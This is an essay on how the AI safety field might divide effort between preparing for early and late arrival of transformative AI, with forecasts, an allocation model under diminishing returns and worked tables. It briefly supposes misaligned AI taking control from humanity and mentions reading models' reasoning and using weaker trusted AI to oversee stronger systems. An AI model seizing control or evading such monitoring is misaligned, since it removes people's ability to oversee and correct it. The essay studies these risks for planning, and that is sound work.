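# Diminishing Returns and the Case for Spreading AI Safety Effort Across Possible Arrival Dates

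## Choosing which arrival dates to prepare for

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, a goal they call alignment. Others work on the laws, company rules and treaties that govern how developers build and release these systems. The field has limited time and money, and its members do not know when AI that could overturn civilisation will arrive. Some expect it within a year or two, while other forecasters expect it near the middle of the century. Most safety work does little good if it is finished after such AI arrives. The field therefore has to choose, deliberately or by default, how much effort to put into preparing for an early arrival and how much for a late one.

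The arrival of transformative AI sets the deadline. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, or to take it over if misaligned (if its aims conflict with those of the people it serves). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives examples of where the threshold might lie. AI might be able to seize control from humanity if it were misaligned, or it might have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubled the global rate of technological progress. His critics point out that these could happen in different years, and that people might argue for a long time over whether any of them had happened. Ord accepts that the term is vague but doubts that a sharper definition would help. One popular definition uses the date when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely. A planner who had that date would still have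 to work out how it relates to the date by which researchers must have solved alignment. The forecast might also depend on the last one per cent of jobs, which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility.

Since nobody knows the arrival date, it is useful to ask forecasters for a timeline distribution, meaning their probabilities for each possible date. Forecasters often summarize it with a median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that arrival comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later.

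### What the date does to a plan

Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably still have the same president, and the leading companies and main techniques will look much as they do now. A plan that relies on present techniques makes sense then. For instance, current models work through problems in ordinary language, and researchers can read this reasoning for signs of trouble. A safety team could improve this monitoring within months and apply it to systems much like today's.

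Now suppose the date is 2035. When Ord made this comparison in March 2026, he noted that nine years earlier there had been no large language models and no transformers, the neural network design behind them. The core technology could be replaced again by 2035, and the monitoring method might then have nothing to monitor. Ord also suggests that China might have overtaken the West in chips by then, because American export controls would have given it 13 years and a strong motive to build its own industry, and that double-digit unemployment might have changed what regulation voters would accept.

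The later date does allow work that takes years to mature, and founding a research field is the clearest example. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to start. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Someone who set out today to found a similar field would, by 2028, have only a few students halfway through their doctorates.

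Slow projects can make sense even for people who are not confident that transformative AI will arrive late. Ord gives the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact, from planning it to the year or so after publication. He gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. A person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so a reduction of that size will often leave the ranking unchanged. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should stay with it about half the time. How far that holds for anyone else depends on the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates.

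### How wide the distributions are

Ord's central claim is that lasting disagreement among experts should lead a person to hold a broad distribution over arrival dates rather than join a "short timelines" or "long timelines" camp. One of his reasons is that anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that equally informed people on the other side see the matter more clearly. He also observes that most of the experts the public sees as committed to one date have broad distributions themselves.

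Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until progress explodes. Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides it by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On these numbers, anyone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be preparing for the wrong term about two times in three. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

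Kokotajlo's and Ord's probabilities give very different discounts for work that pays off late. Take a project that will pay off only in January 2033, when the next presidential term ends. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, there is a 63% chance (28% plus 35%) that it comes too late, so it keeps 37% of its value. Ord's five-year book kept 80%. The periods are not quite the same length, but most of the gap comes from the forecasts.

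Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are answering different questions. In 2023 the 2,778 AI researchers who answered the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. These forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between answers to two such similar questions shows the risk of comparing medians without checking which question each one comes from.

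Ord's argument from disagreement works only when the experts who disagree are about equally likely to be right. If one group has good evidence that the others have not yet taken in, a narrower view may be reasonable. By the end of 2026, some forecasters thought they had such evidence.

### What changed during 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter.

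On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of the pace of work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the AI models themselves. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish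 of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. These forecasts supersede the figures by presidential term that Ord used.

Other people's forecasts also moved earlier, though by less. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches the full range of human abilities, was five to ten years off. By October 2026 he was naming 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has also acknowledged that he uses some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his dates may be partly advocacy.

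The November forecasts are still uncertain. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a speed-up to anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mother Jones found that even within the safety community, most people still think the extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks behind the short forecasts overstate what AI can do, because test designers choose tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He says that in OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But his data come from OpenAI and Google, and METR's come from Anthropic,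 so both could be right about the companies they studied.

Individual forecasters also move their estimates back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past statements, which show his median moving from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November. A year later he wrote that the explosion would probably come in 2027. Less than three months before the METR study, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave under a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. A single surprise like this suggests, but does not prove, that the distribution was too narrow.

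At the other end, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting world events) still expects a much later date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, gives the expert median from the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey as 2050. The survey sets a high bar, requiring AI to beat professionals in the top tenth on the great bulk of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel answered before the METR study appeared. Such groups may also tend to underestimate progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.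 Todd, who sits on the same panel, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most of these misses were about benchmarks and revenue, however. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which fits Naam's complaint that test scores improve faster than practical use.

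The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland and his co-authors call for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments or companies listened, arrival would move later, possibly by many years, and a planner has to include that possibility in the distribution. So probability has shifted towards early dates since Ord wrote, perhaps by a lot, but some remains on later dates. Lifland and his co-authors still give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not exist at the start of 2028.

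### Two ways to spend the effort

It helps to simplify the distribution of arrival dates into scenarios, starting with two, one in which transformative AI arrives early and one in which it arrives late. Each scenario has a probability and what safety researchers call leverage, the expected impact of effort if that scenario occurs.

One way to choose is to multiply each scenario's probability by the leverage of preparing for it, then put all effort into the scenario with the highest result. Supporters of this rule usually think it favors early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now and the world is less prepared. It can do so even when early arrival is the less likely scenario. Suppose early arrival has a 30% probability, and effort aimed at it has three times the leverage of effort aimed at late arrival. Early arrival then scores 0.9 and late arrival 0.7, so all effort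 goes to early arrival. But a small change in probability can reverse the result. With the same leverage and a 20% probability of early arrival, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and all effort should go to late arrival. The switch happens at 25%. Careful forecasters have changed their estimates so much within a single year that a field following this rule strictly might have to reverse course every few months.

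The other answer is to divide the effort. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short topic page on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible), says the best strategy for a community is probably a mixture of work aimed at different time horizons. In favor of near-term work, it notes that such work is easier to aim and that nobody else can do it later. In favor of longer-term work, it notes that future risks may be larger and that building capacity now could increase the total effort people eventually put in. These considerations are reasonable, but they don't show that a mixture is best. They might only show that the two scenarios are about equally worth working on, and if one is even slightly better, the first answer still implies that everyone should work on that one.

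Preparing for a mixture of dates also needs a better justification than that it feels safer. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that have no fallback if AI takes longer to arrive. That is sound advice for the field as a whole, but a fallback takes effort away from the main plan, and someone has to show that the trade is worth it. Ord warns against choosing a plan because it would leave the least regret rather than because it does the most good. He wants the community to cover every plausible period, with individuals specialising in whatever they are well placed to do, and he suspects that safety professionals already go beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. Others think the field does too much research that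 could only help if there are many years left.

Returns to effort on a scenario diminish when each additional unit of work achieves less than the one before, as happens when the most promising projects and the best-suited people come first. If returns diminish fast enough, then even if the first worker does the most good on one scenario, at some point the next worker will do more good on another. A field that wants to do the most good would then divide its effort across scenarios, even if nobody in it were risk-averse.

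## Why diminishing returns favour a mixture

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares the choice to one facing a town beneath a volcano, where experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in ten or more. He says the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. His advice depends on diminishing returns, because if every extra planner saved as many lives as the one before, the town might do better to put everyone on the evacuation plan.

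A planner can use a small model to work out how fast returns must fall before splitting effort across arrival dates is worthwhile, and how uneven the split should be. Such models date back to at least 2015, when *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared one more unit of work on AI that arrives within 20 years with one more unit on AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. A project abstract from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, also proposed a model that would combine uncertainty about scenarios with diminishing returns.

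### The allocation model

A planner has a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among scenarios. Each scenario has a weight, w. This is the probability that the scenario happens, multiplied by its stakes (how much depends on the outcome) and its tractability (how much a given amount of work can change the outcome). The effort that goes to a scenario is x, and the curve f(x) describes how the benefit grows with effort. With one early and one late scenario, the expected benefit is

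w(early) × f(x(early)) + w(late) × f(x(late))

and the planner wants to make this sum as large as possible while the two amounts of effort add up to B. Extra scenarios just add terms to the sum.

The weight leaves out how much effort a scenario already has. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares arrival dates by leverage, which falls as a scenario receives more effort. In the allocation model, extra effort leaves the weight unchanged and moves the scenario to a flatter part of the curve f(x). A planner who raised the weight of early arrival because few people work on it would count that neglect twice, since the curve already accounts for it.

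The marginal return in a scenario is its weight times the slope of the curve at the current level of effort, or w × f′(x). Suppose the marginal return is 5 in the early scenario and 3 in the late one. Moving a small unit of effort from late to early loses 3 and gains 5, so the planner should move it. As effort moves across, the early scenario gets more crowded and its marginal return drops, while the late scenario's return rises. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

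w(early) × f′(x(early)) = w(late) × f′(x(late))

The same must hold between any two scenarios that get effort. A scenario should get nothing if even its first unit of effort would do less good than the last unit spent elsewhere. If returns diminish at every level of effort, an allocation that meets these conditions is the best possible.

With linear returns, the marginal value of effort in each scenario stays constant, so moving effort between scenarios never closes the gap between them. The whole budget should therefore go to the scenario with the higher weight, however small its lead. Putting everything into the best scenario is a special case of this model, correct if returns do not diminish at all.

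### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that early arrival has a probability of 0.25 and late arrival 0.75, and that stakes times tractability is 4 for early arrival and 1 for late arrival. Each scenario's weight is the product of the two, so early arrival gets 1 and late arrival 0.75. The budget is 100 researcher-years, nobody else will add effort later, and work aimed at one scenario does nothing for the other. The benefit in each scenario grows with the square root of effort (a returns exponent of 0.5).

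If all 100 researcher-years go to early arrival, the expected benefit is √100, or 10. If the planner moves one researcher-year to late arrival, early arrival loses 0.05 and late arrival gains 0.75. Moving a second one loses another 0.05 and gains 0.31. As more researcher-years move, the gains shrink and the losses slowly grow, until the marginal return is 0.0625 in both, with 64 researcher-years on early arrival and 36 on late arrival. The expected benefit is then 8 from early arrival plus 4.5 from late arrival (0.75 × √36), or 12.5, which is 25% more than 10.

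Moving fairly far from this split lowers the result only slightly. An even split gives 12.4, about 1% below the best result. Dividing the effort in proportion to the probabilities, 25 to early arrival and 75 to late, gives 11.5, or 8% below. The extremes do worse, and putting everything on late arrival gives only 7.5.

The same steps work for any exponent. If the benefit is x to the power a, the slope is a × x^(a−1), and setting the marginal returns equal makes each scenario's share proportional to w^(1/(1−a)). With a = 0.5 that power is 2, so the shares are in the ratio of 1² to 0.75², or 64 to 36. With a = 0.9 the power is 10, and the same weights give a split of about 95 to 5. If returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the slope is 1/x. Then w/x must be the same in every scenario, so each scenario's share is proportional to its weight.

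For the example's weights of 1 and 0.75, the results are:

| Returns | Effect of doubling effort in a scenario | Early share | Late share | Gain over putting everything on early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a = 1) | benefit × 2 | 100% | 0% | none |
| a = 0.9 | benefit × 1.87 | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| a = 0.7 | benefit × 1.62 | 72% | 28% | 10% |
| a = 0.5 | benefit × 1.41 | 64% | 36% | 25% |
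| a = 0.3 | benefit × 1.23 | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| Logarithmic | adds a fixed amount | 57% | 43% | undefined |

The last cell has no figure because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so leaving late arrival with no effort would count as infinitely bad. No real scenario is like that. To get a percentage, a planner would have to specify how much work each scenario already has.

Diminishing returns alone are a weak reason to spread effort. At a = 0.9, returns diminish, with doubled effort bringing only 87% more benefit, but the best mixture beats putting everything on early arrival by only about half of one per cent. The cost of running a second research programme could easily outweigh that gain. An even split, which was nearly perfect at a = 0.5, is now about 6% worse than putting everything on early arrival. Anyone who defends a mixture on these grounds has to argue that returns to safety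 work fall quickly, which is an empirical question.

The weights must also be fairly close for a mixture to help much. If late arrival had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.75, the best plan would put 99% of the effort on early arrival even at a = 0.5, and would raise the expected benefit by only about 0.5% over putting all of it there.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are logarithmic when nobody knows how hard a problem is, because a reasonable person would then spread their guesses over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve, with each factor of ten equally likely. Then 100 researcher-years give a one in three chance of solving it, and 1,000 give two in three. Going from 100 to 200 adds about 10 percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes ten times as much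 additional work. The marginal return is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the total effort, which makes total returns logarithmic.

The argument applies only within the range over which the guesses are spread. In this illustration, the first ten researcher-years have no chance of solving the problem, and any work beyond 10,000 is wasted. The argument also treats each scenario as a single problem that somebody either solves or doesn't, but much safety work, such as improving the monitoring of current models, probably helps by degrees.

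Cotton-Barratt asked where the next unit of work would do more good, rather than solving for the best split. A planner makes the same comparison to check whether marginal returns are equal. He collected rough estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre in Oxford. Their median guess was that early arrival was about a fifth as likely as late arrival. But they also thought that early work was somewhat easier to aim, and that AI arriving late would have received about ten times as much safety work in total. In one version of his model, today's work has no effect on how much others do later, and the next unit was about three times as valuable on early arrival. In a second version, today's work attracts more work, and the next unit was about one and a half times as valuable on late arrival.

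He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two versions. If early work is three times as valuable at the margin, the field has too little of it and should add more until the ratio falls to one. He held this conclusion only weakly, because switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse it. He was more confident that work on one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good opportunity aimed at one will often be better than a typical opportunity aimed at the other. He leaned towards a portfolio of separate efforts for the two scenarios, since a single strategy might not handle both well.

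His estimates are now 11 years old, and much of his "soon" period has already passed, but his treatment of the boundary between the scenarios is still useful. He put it where he thought the useful kinds of work would diverge, and said that anyone who preferred a different cut-off could use it without affecting the structure of the analysis. That is true, but the shares can change a lot. Suppose we divide late arrival in the worked example at a = 0.5 into two scenarios, "fairly late" and "very late", which each have half the weight and need entirely separate work. Early arrival's share rises from 64% to 78%, because squaring the weights reduces the shares of the less likely scenarios disproportionately. Under logarithmic returns it stays at 57%. So unless returns are logarithmic, a planner should divide a period in two only if the halves need different work.

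### Spreading effort without being cautious

In the model, the planner cares only about expected benefit and would accept any gamble that raised it. The case for a mixture therefore does not rest on disliking risk, though people who recommend one often talk about hedging and portfolios, which can suggest that it does.

In the worked example, if AI arrives early, the 64–36 split achieves 32 units of good (4 × √64), compared with 40 if all the effort had gone to early arrival. If AI arrives late, the split achieves 6 units and the concentrated plan achieves nothing. Compared with the concentrated plan, the split therefore has a 25% chance of doing 8 units worse and a 75% chance of doing 6 units better. This is an average gain of 2.5 units (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 8), so even someone indifferent to risk would choose the split.

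An ordinary investor with £100, by contrast, can buy a share without moving its price, so the hundredth pound earns the same return as the first. Suppose one asset has an expected profit of £1 for every pound invested and another has 75p. An investor who cared only about the average would put everything into the first asset and expect a profit of £100. Splitting the money 64–36 would cut the expected profit to £91. Investors diversify anyway because they dislike risk and will accept a lower average return to reduce it. A safety field with sharply diminishing returns gains on average by spreading its effort, because work becomes less productive as more of it goes to one place.

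A planner who disliked risk would choose a different mixture, and the direction of the change would depend on which risk they wanted to avoid. Suppose the planner values each outcome at the square root of the good done, so that going from nothing to a little matters more than going from a lot to slightly more. In the worked example, the early share would fall from 64% to 37%. The work does much less good if AI arrives late (6 units, against 32 if it arrives early), so a cautious planner moves effort to that scenario to avoid ending up with very little. The average benefit falls from 12.5 to 12.0. A planner who was cautious about the state of the world, rather than about the good their own work does, might move effort the other way, towards whichever scenario is more likely to end in catastrophe.

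Ord uses the word "hedging" in a sense that fits the model better than it fits finance. His Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, describes hedging as giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its raw probability would warrant. In the worked example, early arrival has a 25% probability but gets 64% of the effort, because effort there does four times as much good.

Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists planning to minimise regret among the 14 mistakes about timelines that Ord most often sees. Ord returns to his example of a book that takes five years to write and imagines transformative AI arriving while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but writing it could still have been the right decision. He says no textbook on rationality tells people to choose by asking whether they might "feel like a chump".

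The fear of looking foolish can also push people in either direction. Ord worries that it puts people off slow projects. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that, on balance, it was putting people off preparing for early arrival. If someone gives early arrival a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the chance will probably seem in hindsight to have been close to zero. It is hard to ask people to spend 20 years on work that will very likely seem like a waste afterwards. This fear seems to follow whatever view is in fashion, which makes it a poor guide to what will do the most good.

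A formal version of regret avoidance has a more basic flaw, which is that it ignores how likely each scenario is. The planner compares what a split achieves in each scenario with the most any split could achieve there, then chooses the split whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the worked example this puts 76% on early arrival, which leaves a shortfall of 5.1 whichever scenario happens. That is close to the best split, and its expected benefit is within 1% of the maximum. But if the chance of early arrival dropped from 25% to 5%, this method would still put 76% on early arrival, while maximising expected benefit would put about 4% there. The regret-avoiding planner would then do about a third less good on average.

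Diminishing returns can favour a mixture even when the funder has no preference for caution. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants only to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, across a whole distribution of arrival dates. The funder can buy research, or influence over the companies that develop AI, and can save the rest. Spending more in any one year brings diminishing returns. In most of the cases they tried, the best plan spread the spending over many years and divided it roughly equally between research and influence. It generally did 5 to 15% better than spending only the investment income.

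Cook and Corlouer's best plans spread money over years and types of work, which is different from spreading it over arrival scenarios. They stress that the results depend on their guesses about the inputs. They also found that a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save money in case it arrives late. A planner who maximises expected impact can spread effort in some ways and still lean heavily towards one arrival date.

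### How much of the disagreement is about the shares

The best-known reply to Ord's essay came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who accepts that the timeline distribution is wide but thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He gives early arrival a high probability, with about a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He argues that early arrival is more dangerous, that it is easier to prepare for because less will have changed, and that fewer people are working on it. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be useful if AI arrives late. Ord agreed with nearly all of this when Wiblin raised it in their interview. He objected only that these reasons don't apply to everyone, and gave the example of someone with a good chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035.

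Greenblatt's points about probability, danger and ease of preparation all increase the weight on early arrival in the model. His point about how few people work on early arrival is accounted for by the returns curve, and his point about usefulness in both scenarios is accounted for by carry-over. None of these points implies that returns are linear. He clarified beneath *Broad Timelines* that by "most people" he meant at least most of the quality-adjusted labour supply, which could be 64% or 95%. Greenblatt and Ord could therefore both accept the allocation model and disagree about the weights and the exponent. The model rules out only the more extreme position that nobody should prepare for late arrival, and even that is nearly right if returns are close to linear.

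### What the argument assumes

The case for a mixture depends on several assumptions that the worked example makes without testing them.

Late arrival deserves some effort only if the budget is large enough that, with all of it spent on early work, the marginal return there falls below the return on the first unit of late work. If early arrival has a weight of 1, late arrival has a weight of 0.75, and both have the same curve, the slope for early work has to drop by more than a quarter. Square-root and logarithmic curves always meet this condition because they are infinitely steep at zero. They also give the same percentage shares whether the budget is 100 researcher-years or 10,000. Real curves probably start less steeply, so a small field that still has plenty of equally good early projects should put everyone on early arrival. A single contributor whose effort is too small to move along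 the curve should also put all their work in one place, wherever the marginal return is highest.

The case for a mixture assumes that returns diminish from the first unit of effort. Some projects, however, achieve little until they reach a critical size, and until then each extra person adds more than the last. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve of this kind. Where the curve is getting steeper, a split with equal marginal returns can be the worst one available, because both efforts remain too small to work.

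This argument assumes that work aimed at one scenario does nothing for another. If work aimed at early arrival also helped when AI arrived late, as Greenblatt expects, putting all effort into early arrival would partly cover late arrival too, and a separate effort for late arrival would add less.

In the model, one planner spends one budget now and nobody adds effort later. If AI arrives late, people will have had many more years to work on safety, and they may do much of the work for that scenario whatever today's planner decides. Cotton-Barratt's formula allows for this by counting all the work a scenario will receive before its deadline, which is why his colleagues' guess of ten times more work on late arrival had a large effect on his result.

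## How probability, stakes and tractability set each scenario's share

A scenario's weight is its probability times its stakes times its tractability, so doubling any one of these doubles the weight. Unlike stakes and tractability, probabilities must add up to 1 across all the scenarios, so a planner who raises the probability of early arrival has to lower the probability of at least one other scenario.

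### Probability

To see how much probability matters, take the worked example again and change only the chance of early arrival, keeping stakes times tractability at 4 for early arrival and 1 for late arrival. Early arrival's share of the effort is then:

| Probability of early arrival | Linear returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 16% | 31% |
| 20% | any split | 50% | 50% |
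| 25% | 100% | 64% | 57% |
| 35% | 100% | 82% | 68% |
| 50% | 100% | 94% | 80% |

With linear returns, the whole budget moves from one scenario to the other when the probability passes 20%. With logarithmic returns, raising the probability from 10% to 35% moves a little over a third of the effort.

Actual forecasts differ by more than that. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by about autumn 2028, while Lifland and his co-authors now think AI will probably reach a similar point during 2027. With square-root returns, switching from a 25% to a 50% chance of early arrival would raise the early share from 64% to 94%.

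Part of the difference depends on where the planner sets the cut-off between early and late arrival. On Greenblatt's numbers, the probability of early arrival is 25% if the early period lasts two and a half years and 50% if it lasts five. A longer early period includes worlds that are less like today's, and its stakes and tractability may also differ. A planner who moves the cut-off has to estimate probability, stakes and tractability again.

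Averaging several experts' probabilities can count the same opinions more than once if each expert has already adjusted towards the others. Greenblatt says he usually avoids this by stating numbers close to his own view. Deferring to other people would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later, though he doubts this would change much.

### Stakes

In a research note published on 22 January 2026, Forethought argues that the value of preventing an AI takeover may depend on when it happens, because the future saved may be better in some scenarios than in others.

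The note compares three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, and software improvements make it more capable very quickly. Most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. By 2035, AI at least as capable as today's has had about a decade to spread through the economy, progress after automation is probably slower, and China has a substantial chance of being in the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower still, which may give people time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the transition.

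Forethought separates two ways of improving the outcome. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI takes control from humanity. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if AI does not take over, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage*, gives a formula that adds them together:

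(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale from 0 (a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best future that people could achieve). The letter b marks the default outcome, and x marks the outcome with the extra work. Suppose that by default the probability is 80% and the value is 0.27. Raising the probability by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. Raising the value by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, about three times as much, although it might also be much harder. Takeover work is worth more when the future is likely to be good, and trajectory work is worth more when humanity is likely to avoid a takeover.

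Two people, named in the note only as Mia and Will, each estimated the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. The table lists Mia's figure first and Will's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
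| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society does not fix on bad values or fail to bargain between different ones | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Will's values are much lower than Mia's, mostly because Will sets a higher bar for good enough values. That would matter a lot to someone comparing AI safety with another cause. It matters less here, because the split between scenarios depends only on the ratios. Both put 2035 highest. Mia's value for 2035 is 29% above 2027 and 93% above 2045, while Will's is 54% above 2027 and 58% above 2045. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.157. Using that instead of 0.14 makes little difference to what follows.)

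The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because a sudden explosion in capabilities makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to control the outcome. In the 2045 scenario, the world would also spend more years exposed to risks such as engineered pandemics before more advanced AI could help prevent them.

The next table shows the share of effort each scenario would get under these values. It assumes that all three scenarios are equally tractable, which Forethought does not claim. The first two rows also treat them as equally likely. The last two use invented probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to represent someone who largely accepts the November forecasts. Shares are listed in the order 2027, 2035, 2045, and some sets don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

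| Probabilities | Values | Linear | Square-root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Mia | all to 2035 | 32 / 53 / 14 | 34 / 44 / 23 |
| Equal | Will | all to 2035 | 23 / 55 / 22 | 28 / 44 / 28 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | Mia | all to 2027 | 70 / 29 / 1 | 57 / 37 / 6 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | Will | all to 2027 | 62 / 37 / 2 | 52 / 40 / 8 |

Diminishing returns reduce the effect of the values on each scenario's share. Mia rates 2035 nearly twice as highly as 2045, but with equal probabilities and logarithmic returns, 2045 still gets almost a quarter of the effort. Disagreement between Mia and Will also matters little. If Will's values were right and the planner used the shares that Mia's values imply under logarithmic returns, the loss would be equivalent to about 1% of the budget.

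Both sets of estimates depend heavily on a forecast about China. Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate every other country) in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If China's chance in 2045 were still 10%, America's were 75%, and Mia's last two probabilities stayed at their 2035 levels, the value for 2045 would be about 0.30, the highest of the three. With linear returns and equal probabilities, the whole budget would move from 2035 to 2045. With logarithmic returns, the share for 2045 would rise from 23% to a little under 40%.

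Forethought calls the note behind these numbers rough, and Mia describes several of them as "illegible guesses". The calculation counts only the chance of a nearly ideal future, which Mia and Will themselves consider too strong a simplification. Before the exercise, they thought the future would probably be better if AI arrived later. Afterwards, they said that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest scenario first. Their general point is that the comparison should include the value of the future, and they want readers to take away that point rather than the figures.

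For trajectory work, the stakes are the chance of avoiding a takeover. Forethought thinks this chance is higher if AI arrives later, because society would have spent more on safety by then and slower progress would make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to watch over stronger ones. However, today's models learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. The note gives no probabilities. If the chances were 70%, 80% and 90% for the three scenarios, and the scenarios were equally likely and equally tractable with logarithmic returns, their shares would be 29%, 33% and 38%.

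### Tractability

Because the stakes are lower in the 2027 scenario, a person should aim at it rather than 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there on Mia's figures, or 54% more on Will's. For example, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to be able to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

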